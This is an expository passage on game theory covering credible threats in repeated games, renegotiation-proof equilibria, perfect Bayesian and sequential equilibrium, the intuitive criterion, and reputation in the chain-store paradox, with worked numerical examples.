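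Mailath and colleagues note that an entry game has this structure if the entrant can enter on a small or a large scale and the incumbent can fight. They also give an example in which the conflict is between two punishers. Ann offers Bob a bribe of x and Carol a bribe of 10 − x, and both have to refuse. If the future reward for refusing cannot depend on x, it must be worth 10 to each, since either might be offered the whole 10. But the second round has only 10 to share. Rewarding each with the amount they refused, x for Bob and 10 − x for Carol, solves the problem.

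### A game in which credibility removes outcomes

In a game of simultaneous moves, each player's worst subgame perfect equilibrium determines which threats are available. In Fudenberg and Maskin's example of a game without full dimensionality, that equilibrium gives each player far more than the minmax payoff.

Ann, Bob and Carol each choose heads or tails. Each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so each player's minmax payoff is 0.

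Suppose the players agree to follow a public draw. With probability 0.1 all three choose heads, and with probability 0.9 Ann and Bob choose heads while Carol chooses tails. The average payoff is 0.1. On the second kind of draw, Carol could get 1 by switching to heads. If Ann and Bob respond by choosing differently from each other forever, she gets 0 from then on, so deviating is worth 1 − δ. Complying is worth 0.1δ, so she complies if δ ≥ 10/11, and the agreement is then a Nash equilibrium.

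The threat is not credible. If Ann plays heads and Bob plays tails, Carol's choice matches one of them, and the other could get 1 by switching to match. Rewarding Ann and Bob for carrying out the punishment cannot help, because Carol would get the same reward. No subgame perfect equilibrium of this game pays less than 1/4, for any δ below 1.

First, whatever the players do in a round, one of them can get at least 1/4 in that round. Let a, b and c be the probabilities with which Ann, Bob and Carol choose heads. At least two of these are on the same side of 1/2, say a and b. If both are at least 1/2, Carol can choose heads and match the other two with probability ab, which is at least 1/4. If both are at most 1/2, she can choose tails and match them with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), which is also at least 1/4.

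Second, let m be the greatest lower bound on the average payoffs of all subgame perfect equilibria. Take any such equilibrium and call its average payoff w. In the first round, some player can deviate and get at least 1/4. What follows is again a subgame perfect equilibrium, so it pays at least m. As the deviation must not be profitable,

w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δm.

This holds for every subgame perfect equilibrium, including those with payoffs as close to m as we like, so m ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δm. Subtracting δm from both sides and dividing by 1 − δ gives m ≥ 1/4.

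Tossing a fair coin in every round is a stage-game equilibrium with an expected payoff of 1/4, and Friedman's theorem covers every payoff above that. Patient players can therefore reach any average payoff from 1/4 to 1 in a subgame perfect equilibrium, but any average above 0 in a Nash equilibrium. More patience does not close this gap, although the gap disappears if players do not discount future payoffs at all.

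The result depends on the three players having identical interests. If the players belong to overlapping generations, entering and leaving the game at different times, their interests differ. *Characterizing the Feasible Payoff Set of OLG Repeated Games* (2023) shows that the feasible payoffs of the same game can then form a three-dimensional region.

### The renegotiation objection

Subgame perfection requires that no player would abandon a punishment alone. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) object that the players might abandon it together. If Ann defects in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under grim trigger, both players get 0 in every later round, although they could agree to overlook the defection and return to 1 each. If Ann expects Bob to agree, the threat does not deter her. Farrell and Maskin also find it inconsistent to assume that players who believe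 cooperation is possible would give it up forever because one of them cheated once.

Farrell and Maskin (1989) call a subgame perfect equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if no continuation it prescribes after one history is worse for both players than the one it prescribes after another. Bernheim and Ray (1989) independently arrived at the same definition in *Collective dynamic consistency in repeated games*. Grim trigger fails the test because each player gets 0 in the punishment phase and 1 in the cooperative phase.

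Cooperation can still survive if the punishment benefits the punisher. Suppose that after Ann defects, she has to cooperate for one round while Bob defects, and then both go back to cooperating. If she refuses, she has to serve the same penance in the next round. At δ = 0.9, her average payoff at the start of the penance is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, and Bob's is 0.2 + 0.9 = 1.1. Bob would get only 1 by forgiving her, so he has no reason to do it. The penance deters defection, and Ann is willing to serve it, whenever δ ≥ 1/2, which is the same patience that grim trigger requires.

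In general, an agreement that gives each player i a payoff of uᵢ needs a pair of actions for punishing each player. Under that pair, the offender cannot get more than uᵢ even with the best reply, and the punisher gets at least the agreed payoff. The game with C and D has no such actions for the agreement worth 0.2 each, since holding Ann to 0.2 or less leaves Bob with a negative payoff. The round of mutual D that made the threat credible therefore fails the new test. In this game, the condition rules out all individually rational payoffs except 1 each, which the players get by always playing C.

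In other games, renegotiation rules out attractive outcomes. Patient firms that compete on quantity can split the monopoly profit in almost any way in a subgame perfect equilibrium, but in Farrell and Maskin's example, only splits that give each firm more than one ninth are weakly renegotiation-proof. If the firms compete on price, each has to get almost a third. In a version of rock, paper, scissors in which a tie pays both players nothing, patient players could average 1/2 each by taking turns at winning, but only the stage-game equilibrium payoff of 1/3 each survives renegotiation.

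That game is exceptional, however. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that in almost all finite two-player games, patient players have a weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium such that no feasible outcome is better for both. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found a counterexample to a step in Farrell and Maskin's proof that their conditions are sufficient, and gave a correct proof with slightly stricter conditions. This correction does not affect the limits on how firms can split their profits, which rest on the conditions being necessary. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) finds that the original proof holds for games in which players can also exchange costless messages.

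Even defecting forever in the prisoner's dilemma is weakly renegotiation-proof, because it never prescribes anything better that the players could switch to. Farrell and Maskin therefore also define a strong version, which excludes any equilibrium with a continuation that is worse for both players than some other weakly renegotiation-proof equilibrium. But in some games, including their example of price competition, no equilibrium meets that standard. Bernheim and Ray weaken the requirement so that some equilibria always meet it. Under their version, a set of equilibria may qualify even though both players would prefer something in a rival set, provided that the rival set is open to the same objection.

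Others have questioned whether players would renegotiate so easily. In a survey of these replies, Farrell and Maskin describe David Pearce's proposal that players should not abandon a punishment for a plan that needs equally bad punishments. On this view, the loss from renegotiation vanishes as δ approaches 1. Peter DeMarzo assumes that the original agreement remains in force as a social norm, so any player can insist on returning to it. Geir Asheim uses a similar assumption to explain why the offender might refuse to be forgiven. If Ann and Bob agree to skip her punishment, Bob can cheat her in the next round and then appeal to the norm. Neither of them was following the norm, so Bob goes unpunished and Ann ends up worse off than if she had accepted her punishment.

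These replies differ about what players can agree on after an agreement has been broken, which the rules of a repeated game do not specify. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* describes treating renegotiation satisfactorily as a long-standing challenge.

### Equilibria that do not depend on exact patience

Credibility can also depend on how precisely the players know δ. In *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games*, Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) study strategies that remain an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. The name refers to the statistician David Blackwell, who used the same criterion for single-person decisions. Permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium meets this criterion, and so does the single round of mutual D, which works at every δ of at least 5/6.

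A punishment that requires randomising often stops being credible when the discount factor δ changes slightly. Suppose a punisher has to mix between two actions, one of which has a payoff 1 lower in the current round. The later reward for choosing that action must be worth exactly 1 in today's terms, or the punisher will not be willing to mix. A reward that is exactly right at δ = 0.95 is slightly too large at 0.96, so the punisher always chooses the action with the lower current payoff. The player being punished can predict this and exploit it.

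Cavounidis and colleagues prove that a player in a Blackwell equilibrium randomises only between actions that give the same payoff in the current round. The player must be indifferent between those actions at every discount factor δ in some interval. The difference in total payoff between two actions is a sum of terms in 1, δ, δ² and so on, and this sum can be zero throughout an interval only if every term is zero, including the term for the current round. No future reward can therefore offset a difference in current payoffs across the whole interval.

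This limits how hard players can punish. In one example, the standard minmax payoff is 1/2, but reaching it requires the punisher to mix in an action that always gives them a lower payoff than another. The harshest punishment that satisfies the new condition leaves the punished player with 3/4, compared with 1 if the punisher does not randomise at all. The folk theorem still holds under full dimensionality if this higher floor replaces the minmax payoff.

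Much less of this holds if players cannot see each other's actions. If they see only a noisy public signal, such as a market price, and have no public random draw to coordinate on, then in almost all games they can randomise only by playing a stage-game equilibrium. If each player instead receives a separate private signal, and the signals are independent given the actions, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma is the stage-game equilibrium in every round.

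### How much subgame perfection selects

The table shows how patient players have to be to sustain an agreement in four of the games.

| Game and agreed payoff | Nash equilibrium if | Subgame perfect equilibrium if |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 1 each | δ ≥ 1/2 | δ ≥ 1/2 |
| Game with C and D, 0.2 each | δ ≥ 5/6 | δ ≥ 5/6 |
| "Destroy the World", 5 each | δ ≥ 1/6 | δ ≥ 4/5 |
| Three-player matching, 0.1 each | δ ≥ 10/11 | never, for δ < 1 |

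Fudenberg and Maskin (1990) ask when Nash equilibrium and subgame perfect equilibrium allow exactly the same payoffs at a given discount factor δ, not only in the limit as δ approaches 1. The payoffs are the same whenever, for each player, some subgame perfect equilibrium gives that player exactly their minmax payoff, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

The game with C and D has a credible punishment for every δ ≥ 1/2. Both players play D, and then a public draw decides whether they switch to C forever, with probability (1 − δ)/δ, or repeat the round of D. The average payoff is −(1 − δ) + (1 − δ) = 0, which is also what a player gets by refusing to play D. Below 1/2, nobody will play D even for a payoff of 1 in every later round, so C forever is the only equilibrium outcome with or without subgame perfection. Subgame perfection therefore removes the threat of D forever but doesn't change the set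 of equilibrium payoffs at any δ.

Fudenberg and Maskin give two conditions that together guarantee the same result for patient players in general. The list of minmax payoffs must lie inside the feasible set, not on its edge, and each player must have some action that pays less than their minmax payoff while the others are minmaxing that player. "Destroy the World" fails the second condition, since Ann gets 0 from either action when Bob plays R.

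When players know each other's payoffs and are very patient, subgame perfection therefore changes which threats they can use far more than it changes what they can achieve. It excludes payoffs if players are less patient or, as in the matching game, if their interests coincide too closely. It restricts observable behaviour even less. Rasmusen points out that it puts virtually no restriction on behaviour over any finite stretch of an infinitely repeated game. If players are very patient, a hundred rounds of strange play at the start barely lower their average payoffs, and they will go through with those rounds if they expect a good agreement afterwards and a credible punishment for skipping any of them.

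## Beliefs and perfect Bayesian equilibrium when types are unknown

So far we have judged whether a punishment is credible by looking at the subgame that starts after a deviation. When players have private types, there may be no such subgame.

### An empty threat that passes the test

In the entry game in Rasmusen's *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information* (2005), the entrant is weak or strong with probability 1/2 each, and only the entrant knows which. Either type gets 40 if the incumbent accommodates it, −10 if the incumbent fights and 0 if it stays out. The incumbent gets 50 from accommodating either type. In the version called Entry Deterrence II, the incumbent gets 0 from fighting a strong entrant and 1 from fighting a weak one.

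Fighting is therefore a mistake against both types. Yet there is a Nash equilibrium in which both types stay out and the incumbent plans to fight. As in the simpler entry game, the plan does not lower the incumbent's payoff because the incumbent never has to carry it out.

Subgame perfection does not exclude this equilibrium. After entry the incumbent cannot tell which type it is facing, so no subgame starts there. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Rasmusen writes that the implausible equilibrium survives "by a technicality".

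According to lecture notes from MIT, if payoffs in a repeated game depend on an initial move by Nature, the original game is the only proper subgame, even if players see each other's actions at the end of every round. After a hundred rounds, Ann and Bob know each other's past actions, but Ann still does not know which type Nature drew for Bob. We have to specify her beliefs about his type before we can ask whether punishing him is optimal for her.

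### Strategies with beliefs attached

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, proposed to do this at every point where a player might have to move, including points off path. A belief is a list of the probabilities that a player puts on the things they cannot see, such as the other player's type. In a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the strategies and beliefs together meet two conditions:

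1. Sequential rationality: wherever a player might have to move, their strategy for the rest of the game is optimal, given their beliefs and the other players' strategies.
2. Bayes' rule: players update their beliefs from the prior by Bayes' rule wherever it applies, assuming that the others follow their equilibrium strategies.

In Entry Deterrence II, Bayes' rule gives the incumbent's belief after entry as

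P(weak | entry) = P(entry | weak) × 1/2 ÷ P(entry).

Let w be this probability. Fighting gives the incumbent an expected payoff of w, which is at most 1, while accommodating gives it 50. No belief makes fighting optimal, so in every perfect Bayesian equilibrium both types enter and the incumbent accommodates them.

If neither type ever enters, P(entry) is 0 and the formula divides by zero. Bayes' rule then does not determine the belief, and the weakest form of perfect Bayesian equilibrium allows any belief. Sequential equilibrium is stricter. Like Selten's test with mistakes, it assumes that players make every possible mistake with some small probability, independently of one another, so Bayes' rule gives a belief everywhere. The beliefs in a sequential equilibrium must be the limit of such beliefs as the probabilities of mistakes go to zero. Every sequential equilibrium is both perfect Bayesian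 and subgame perfect.

This requirement mainly prevents players from signaling what they do not know. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, gives an example that we can recast as a sale. A product is good or bad with equal probability, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The buyer gains 1 from buying a good product and loses 2 from buying a bad one. The seller, who only wants to sell, publicly chooses a test. The seller's best choice is a lenient test that passes every good product and half of the bad ones. A product that passes is then good with probability 2/3, which makes the buyer just willing to buy.

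Under the weak definition, there is also an equilibrium in which the seller chooses a perfectly accurate test and sells less often. The seller avoids the lenient test because the buyer would take that choice as proof that the product is bad, even if it passed. But the seller has no information about the product, so the choice can't reveal any. Sequential equilibrium rules this belief out, because the seller is no more likely to pick a test by mistake when the product is bad than when it is good.

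When types are independent and everyone sees all actions, a definition that Drew Fudenberg and Jean Tirole gave in 1991 achieves, without modeling mistakes, much of what sequential equilibrium does. Ann's actions can change beliefs only about Ann, and after a surprise the players keep applying Bayes' rule to their new beliefs. Watson reports that applied researchers seldom use sequential equilibrium, partly because suitable sequences of mistakes are hard to construct and partly because the concept is not defined for games with infinitely many actions. Kreps and Ramey (1987), in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality*, also show that beliefs derived as limits of such sequences need not fit any single conjecture about how the opponents play, contrary to a claim by Kreps and Wilson.

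### Grim trigger when patience is private

Suppose Ann and Bob play the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other gets −1. Each player is independently patient with probability p and knows only their own type. Patient players have discount factor δ, and impatient players have a lower one, δ′.

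Patient players cooperate in the first round and then follow grim trigger. Impatient players defect in every round. The table shows a patient Ann's expected payoff from each choice in the first round.

| | Bob is patient (probability p) | Bob is impatient (probability 1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 1 | −(1 − δ) |
| Ann defects | 2(1 − δ) | 0 |

She cooperates if

p − (1 − p)(1 − δ) ≥ 2p(1 − δ).

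Moving the terms with (1 − δ) to the right gives p ≥ (1 − δ)(1 + p), and subtracting p(1 − δ) from both sides gives pδ ≥ 1 − δ. The condition is therefore

p ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

At δ = 0.8, p has to be at least 0.25 for Ann to cooperate. If p is 0.5, cooperating is worth 0.4 to her and defecting is worth 0.2. If p is 0.1, cooperating is worth −0.08 and defecting is worth 0.04, so she defects, even though she and Bob would cooperate if both were patient and knew it.

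The condition requires Ann's expected gain from cooperating to be at least as large as her loss. Cooperating lowers her payoff by 1 in the first round whatever Bob does. If he is patient, it raises her payoff by 1 in every later round, which is worth δ/(1 − δ) today. Because p cannot exceed 1, the condition also implies δ ≥ 1/2, the threshold for grim trigger when the players know each other's patience.

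An impatient Bob must also prefer his part of the plan. He could imitate a patient player forever, which does not pay if pδ′/(1 − δ′) ≤ 1, or δ′ ≤ 1/(1 + p). He could also cooperate once to win Ann's trust and then defect. This loses him 1 in the first round and gains him 2 in the next if Ann is patient, so it does not pay if 2pδ′ ≤ 1. That inequality holds whenever δ′ ≤ 1/(1 + p). Waiting longer before defecting is never better than both of these options. Since Ann's condition amounts to δ ≥ 1/(1 + p), the plan works for both types if

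δ′ ≤ 1/(1 + p) ≤ δ.

A player with δ′ below 1/2 satisfies this condition for any p and defects after every history. With p = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3, so a player with a discount factor of 0.6 also defects in the first round, although they would cooperate with someone they knew to be patient. For such a player's strategy to be optimal after every history, it must also specify that they keep cooperating if they cooperate by mistake in the first round and the other player cooperates too.

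### What the first round reveals

The two types act differently in the first round, so each player knows the other's type after it. By Bayes' rule, Ann's belief that Bob is patient becomes p ÷ p = 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. Two patient players cooperate from then on. A patient player who meets an impatient one loses 1 in the first round and then defects.

Suppose Bob cooperates in the first round and defects in the second. Neither type does this in equilibrium, so Bayes' rule does not determine what Ann should believe. She may think that he is a patient player who slipped or an impatient one who was posing as patient. Her punishment is credible either way, because both players now defect forever and defection is the best reply to defection whatever their types. Patience does not affect the payoffs of a single round. Permanent mutual defection is therefore an ex post equilibrium,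 meaning that each player's strategy is optimal whatever the true types are.

Uncertainty about the other player's patience does not make the threat less credible here. The equilibrium can fail only in the first round, when a patient player has to risk a loss to learn the other player's type.

### How much doubt cooperation survives

Maor (2010), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, a master's thesis at Tel Aviv University, analyses grim trigger for players with any beliefs about each other's discount factor. Maor shows that one comparison per player is enough in the prisoner's dilemma, so Ann need not separately check that Bob is probably patient enough, that he probably thinks the same of her, and so on without end. Players who would cooperate if types were known do so if the probability that the other will cooperate is above a threshold, and defect if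 it is below. With the payoffs used here, Maor's formula gives a threshold of (1 − δ)/δ, the same as in the two-type example.

A player's threshold depends on their own patience, and this can make cooperation unravel. In Maor's version, mutual cooperation pays 3, mutual defection 1, a lone defector 4 and a lone cooperator 0. With known types, players cooperate if their discount factors are at least 1/3. Suppose instead that each player thinks the other's discount factor is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. At most 2/3 of possible opponents are then patient enough to cooperate. At that probability, cooperating pays only for players with a discount factor of at least 3/7, which leaves 4/7 of opponents. That raises the cutoff to 7/15, and repeating the reasoning brings it ever closer to 1/2.

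With payoffs of 1, 2, −1 and 0, the same steps give cutoffs of 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 4/5 and so on up to 1, so nobody cooperates under this kind of strategy. The result differs from that in Maor's game because mutual cooperation is worth only 1 more per round than mutual defection, compared with 2 in Maor's game, while cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 in both.

A game can also have several equilibria of this kind. If discount factors in Maor's game are 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4 with equal probability, players with 1/2 and 3/4 cooperate in one equilibrium, and only those with 3/4 cooperate in another. A player with 1/2 cooperates only if they expect cooperation with a probability of at least 1/2. That probability is 2/3 in the first equilibrium and 1/3 in the second.

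In Maor's equilibrium, every patient player tries to cooperate at once, so the players find out in a single round whether cooperation is possible. Harrington and Zhao (2012), in *Signaling and tacit collusion in an infinitely repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, study patient players who must reach cooperation through their actions. The longer these players go without cooperating, the less likely they are to cooperate in the next round, and with positive probability they never start. *Faking patience with tacit collusion* considers two firms in a market that switches at random between two states with different incentives to collude. A mildly patient firm may pretend to be patient so that it can profit from a later deviation, which can delay or prevent collusion when the firms strongly believe each other to be patient.

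### Beliefs as threats

In the repeated example, the punishment is optimal whatever the punisher believes. In other games, the best response to a deviation depends on the deviator's type, so whether the threat is credible depends on the punisher's belief. Rasmusen shows this by changing only the incumbent's payoff from fighting a weak entrant in Entry Deterrence II.

| Payoff from fighting a weak entrant | Expected payoff from fighting | Incumbent fights if |
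|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | never |
| 60 | 60w | w ≥ 5/6 |
| 300 | 300w | w ≥ 1/6 |

With a payoff of 300, the prior of 1/2 is enough to make the incumbent fight, so both types can stay out in equilibrium. The incumbent benefits from not knowing the entrant's type, because if it knew that an entrant was strong, it would accommodate, and the strong entrant would enter.

If fighting a weak entrant gives the incumbent 60, then under its prior beliefs it expects 30 from fighting and 50 from accommodating, so it accommodates. Both types therefore enter in one perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In another, both stay out because the incumbent would respond to entry by believing that the entrant is weak with probability 0.9. It would then expect 54 from fighting, so it would carry out its threat. Bayes' rule does not restrict this belief because entry never happens in that equilibrium.

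The threat amounts to "if you deviate, I will believe the worst of you". Sequential rationality cannot rule it out, because no player has to act against their own interest. Sequential equilibrium does not rule it out either, because every perfect Bayesian equilibrium is also sequential in signalling games, in which an informed player moves first and an uninformed one responds (Zeng 2025, *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*). The entrant knows its own type, so nothing prevents weak entrants from entering by mistake nine times as often as strong ones. Rasmusen objects that there is no reason to expect them to.

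A natural remedy is to assume that players keep their prior beliefs after an unexpected move, which removes the equilibrium in which both types stay out. However, the same assumption supports a bad equilibrium in another of Rasmusen's games, where students decide whether to apply to a PhD programme in economics. Ten per cent of them love economics and 90 per cent hate it, and the university cannot tell them apart. If nobody applies, everyone gets 0. The table lists the student's payoff first.

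| | University admits | University rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Lover applies | 20, 20 | −1, 0 |
| Hater applies | −10, −10 | −1, 0 |

In the sensible equilibrium, lovers apply, haters do not, and the university admits whoever applies. In the other, nobody applies because the university would reject any applicant, even though it would gain from admitting lovers. If it believes that an applicant is a hater with probability h, its expected payoff from admitting them is 20(1 − h) − 10h = 20 − 30h, which is negative when h is above 2/3. At the prior of 0.9, the payoff is −7.

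### The intuitive criterion

In 1987, In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed a test for such beliefs, the intuitive criterion. It applies to any action that no type takes in the equilibrium in question, and it has two steps:

1. Find the types that could do at least as well by taking the action as they do in the equilibrium, if the other player replied in the way most favourable to them. The reply must be optimal under some belief.
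2. Suppose the other player believes that only these types would take the action. If some type would then gain from taking it even under the least favourable optimal reply, the equilibrium fails.

A hater gets −10 or −1 from applying and 0 from staying away, so a hater would not want to apply whatever the university believed. A lover gets 20 if admitted. The university can therefore infer that any applicant is a lover and admits them, so lovers apply. The equilibrium in which nobody applies fails the test.

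Wolitzky (2024), in *Signaling Games*, describes a speech in which the sender asks the receiver to believe that they are one of the types that could gain from the message, since otherwise they would have no reason to send it. This speech does not work in Rasmusen's entry game because both types would gain from entering if the incumbent accommodated them. The criterion therefore does not restrict what the incumbent believes, and the equilibrium in which both types stay out survives.

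The best-known objection to the criterion came from Joseph Stiglitz and appears in Cho and Kreps's paper. Zeng explains it with a version of Michael Spence's model of education. Workers are worth 1 or 2 to employers, who see only how much education a worker has and pay what they expect that worker to be worth. Education does not make workers more productive. An amount m of education costs a less productive worker m and a more productive one m/2.

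Suppose only 10 per cent of workers are less productive. In one equilibrium nobody gets any education and everyone earns 1.9. In another, more productive workers separate themselves by choosing m = 1, which leaves them with 2 − 0.5 = 1.5, and the others get 1. Every worker is better off in the first equilibrium, but the intuitive criterion eliminates it. A less productive worker who deviated to m = 0.15 could get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is less than 1.9, whereas a more productive one could get 2 − 0.075 = 1.925. Employers must therefore attribute m = 0.15 to more productive workers and pay 2 for it, so those workers deviate.

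Stiglitz objects that this argument stops too early, because the criterion changes what employers believe about workers who deviate but not what they believe about everyone else. If the more productive workers choose m = 0.15, employers will infer that anyone without education is worth 1 and pay accordingly. The less productive workers would then choose m = 0.15 too, since it could bring them 1.85 rather than 1. Employers who foresee this will pay only 1.9 for m = 0.15. The more productive workers would then get 1.9 − 0.075 = 1.825, less than they had at the start, so they have no reason to deviate.

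The criterion gives the same answer no matter how few of the workers are less productive. If there were none, the others would earn 2 without any education, but if there is even one in a million, the criterion predicts that the others spend 0.5 on education and keep 1.5. Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive".

Wolitzky generalizes the objection. If players can make speeches that explain their deviations, the speeches and the conclusions that others draw from them should be part of the game. The criterion also becomes weaker with three or more types. Employers can rule out the lowest type only if that type would not gain from the deviation even at the highest type's wage. A middle-type worker who deviates that far can count on being taken for at least the middle type, but not for the highest, and so may not gain from deviating. A stricter test, D1, which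 goes back to Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, assigns a deviation to the types that would gain from it under the widest range of replies. It restores the prediction of costly education for any number of types, but Stiglitz's objection applies to it too.

### Other ways to interpret a surprise

One response to Stiglitz is to compare whole equilibria. *Belief-based refinements in signalling games* (1993), by Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite, argues that some earlier tests have problematic logical foundations and proposes "undefeated" equilibrium instead. The receiver interprets a surprising message by asking in which other equilibrium someone would send it. Zeng's test also compares equilibria, and in the education example it picks the one that gives the more productive workers the higher payoff. That is the equilibrium without education if at most half of the workers are less productive,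 and the one with education otherwise.

Others change the game so that arbitrary beliefs no longer matter. Wolitzky describes a model by Tommaso Denti in which the receiver must pay a small cost to observe the sender's action. The receiver would not pay to detect an action that no sender ever takes, and so cannot threaten to respond to it based on a hostile belief.

A third group of models derives beliefs from learning. Long-lived senders try out unusual messages, and receivers learn from experience who sends them, so no message is entirely off path and Stiglitz's objection does not apply. Clark and Fudenberg use such a model in *Justified Communication Equilibrium*, and every equilibrium that meets their definition also passes the intuitive criterion. Wolitzky adds that when all types value the receiver's replies equally, as workers value wages in the education example, Clark and Fudenberg's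 concept selects the same outcomes as D1. A learning model can therefore support the costly education that Stiglitz found implausible.

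## Reputation: how a small doubt makes a threat believable

Suppose the incumbent from the entry game has markets in 20 towns and faces 20 entrants, one after another. Each entrant sees how the incumbent treated the earlier ones. The incumbent still loses 1 by fighting, but it now gains 2 for each later entrant it scares off, so fighting seems worthwhile.

### The chain-store paradox

Backward induction contradicts this. The incumbent has nobody left to deter after the twentieth entrant, so it accommodates that entrant, who therefore comes in whatever happened before. A fight in the nineteenth town cannot influence the twentieth entrant, so the incumbent accommodates the nineteenth too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, all 20 entrants come in and the incumbent earns 0 in total, although it would earn 40 if they all stayed out.

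Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, saw a "disturbing disagreement" between this result and plausible behavior. He found it more natural for the incumbent to fight the early entrants and share the market only near the end. He concluded that explaining how people act requires a theory of limited rationality, in which someone can understand the induction argument and still not act on it.

The paradox depends on a last entrant. With an endless line of entrants and a patient incumbent, the threat is credible even if everyone knows the incumbent's payoffs, because entrants can respond to a single accommodation by always entering. But Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that the endless version has many other equilibria.

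### Ten fights in a row

Suppose the incumbent fights the first ten entrants anyway. By backward induction, the eleventh should still enter and expect no fight. Milgrom and Roberts object that no amount of contrary evidence can change such an entrant's expectation. The induction assumes that the incumbent never fights, but this one has fought ten times. The eleventh entrant has to decide whether those fights were mistakes or whether it has misjudged what the incumbent wants, and backward induction gives it no way to decide.

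Selten's own test with small mistakes would treat the ten fights as ten independent slips. If a slip happens one time in a hundred, the probability of ten in a row is 1 in 10²⁰. An entrant who began with a one-in-a-trillion suspicion that the incumbent likes fighting should now believe it at odds of 100 million to one in favor. The entrant would then stay out, so the early fights would have benefited the incumbent, which gave it a reason to start them.

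Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players should estimate the probability of each later choice and act on those estimates. An incumbent would then fight if it expected fighting to keep out at least half an entrant on average. Kreps and Wilson thought this could explain the intuitive outcome, but objected that it assumes the entrants' behavior rather than deriving it. They kept the equilibrium analysis and made the doubt part of the game.

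### A doubt of 1 per cent

Only the incumbent knows whether it is weak or strong, as in the single-round version of Kreps and Wilson's model. The strong type fights every entrant in the equilibrium below, so it acts like a commitment type, which always plays a fixed strategy regardless of payoff. Let p be the probability an entrant assigns to the incumbent being strong. An entrant gets b if the incumbent accommodates it and b − 1 if the incumbent fights, with b = 1/2 here.

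The last entrant faces a single round, so it stays out if p is above b, or 1/2.

With two entrants left and p above 1/2, the weak type fights the first, because it loses 1 by fighting but gains 2 by keeping the last one out. If p is below 1/2, it cannot always fight in equilibrium. The last entrant would learn nothing from a fight and would come in anyway, so the weak type would lose 1 for no benefit. It cannot always accommodate either, because the last entrant would then take a fight as proof that the incumbent was strong and stay out, so the weak type would gain by fighting. It therefore has to randomise, which it will do only if a fight leaves the last entrant with a belief of exactly 1/2, indifferent between entering and staying out.

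By Bayes' rule, the belief after a fight is p divided by the total probability of a fight. For that to equal 1/2, the probability of a fight must be 2p. The second-last entrant stays out if a fight is more likely than not, which means 2p > 1/2, or p > 1/4. Repeating the argument gives a threshold of 1/8 for the entrant before that. In general, an entrant with n rounds left, counting its own, stays out if p is above bⁿ.

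Suppose there are 20 entrants and p starts at 1 per cent. Since (1/2)⁷ is about 0.8 per cent and (1/2)⁶ about 1.6 per cent, every entrant with at least seven rounds left stays out, which covers the first 14. The table shows what happens if the incumbent fights everyone who comes in.

| Entrant | Rounds left | Threshold | Belief that the incumbent is strong | Chance of a fight | Entrant's choice |
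|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st to 13th | 20 to 8 | 0.4% or less | 1% | 100% | stays out |
| 14th | 7 | 0.8% | 1% | 64% | stays out |
| 15th | 6 | 1.6% | 1% | 32% | enters |
| 16th | 5 | 3.1% | 3.1% | 50% | enters half the time |

The fifteenth entrant is the first to come in. The weak type fights it with a probability of about 31 per cent, and otherwise accommodates. Accommodating reveals its type, and the remaining entrants all come in unopposed. After a fight, the belief rises to 3.1 per cent, exactly the sixteenth entrant's threshold. That entrant is then indifferent and stays out with probability 1/2. This makes the weak type willing to randomise, because it loses 1 by fighting and has an even chance of gaining 2.

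If the sixteenth entrant comes in and is fought, the belief doubles again and the seventeenth is indifferent too. If the sixteenth stays out, nobody learns anything, so the belief remains at 3.1 per cent. The threshold has risen to 6.2 per cent, so the seventeenth entrant comes in for certain. Play can continue until the last town, with the belief rising after every fight and falling to zero after the first accommodation.

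The weak type expects 28 from this game, 2 for each of the first 14 towns and an average of 0 from the rest. With 1,000 entrants, 994 would stay out. The average payoff per town approaches 2 as the number of entrants grows, however small the initial doubt, but it is 0 if there is no doubt.

The number of towns needed depends on how much a fight deters. If b is 0.9, an entrant gains 0.9 from being accommodated and loses only 0.1 in a fight. A 1 per cent doubt then keeps entrants out only if at least 44 towns are left, so the 20-town game loses the reputation-building in its opening rounds. The incumbent also has to be patient. Kreps and Wilson show that a weak type with a discount factor δ below 1/3 accommodates the first entrant who comes in. A single fight was a bad investment below the same threshold earlier.

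Deterrence is not the only sequential equilibrium. Suppose there are two entrants and the incumbent is strong with probability 2/3. In one equilibrium, both types of incumbent accommodate the first entrant, because the second entrant would take a fight as a sign of weakness and enter. Kreps and Wilson rule this out by requiring that a fight never lowers the entrants' belief that the incumbent is strong. With that restriction, the equilibrium path is unique except in borderline cases. In *Kreps and Wilson Chainstore Paradox Article, JET 1982; The Intuitive Criterion* (2004), Rasmusen argues that the intuitive criterion would also exclude this equilibrium, since only a strong incumbent could hope to gain from an unexpected fight.

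### Other doubts with the same effect

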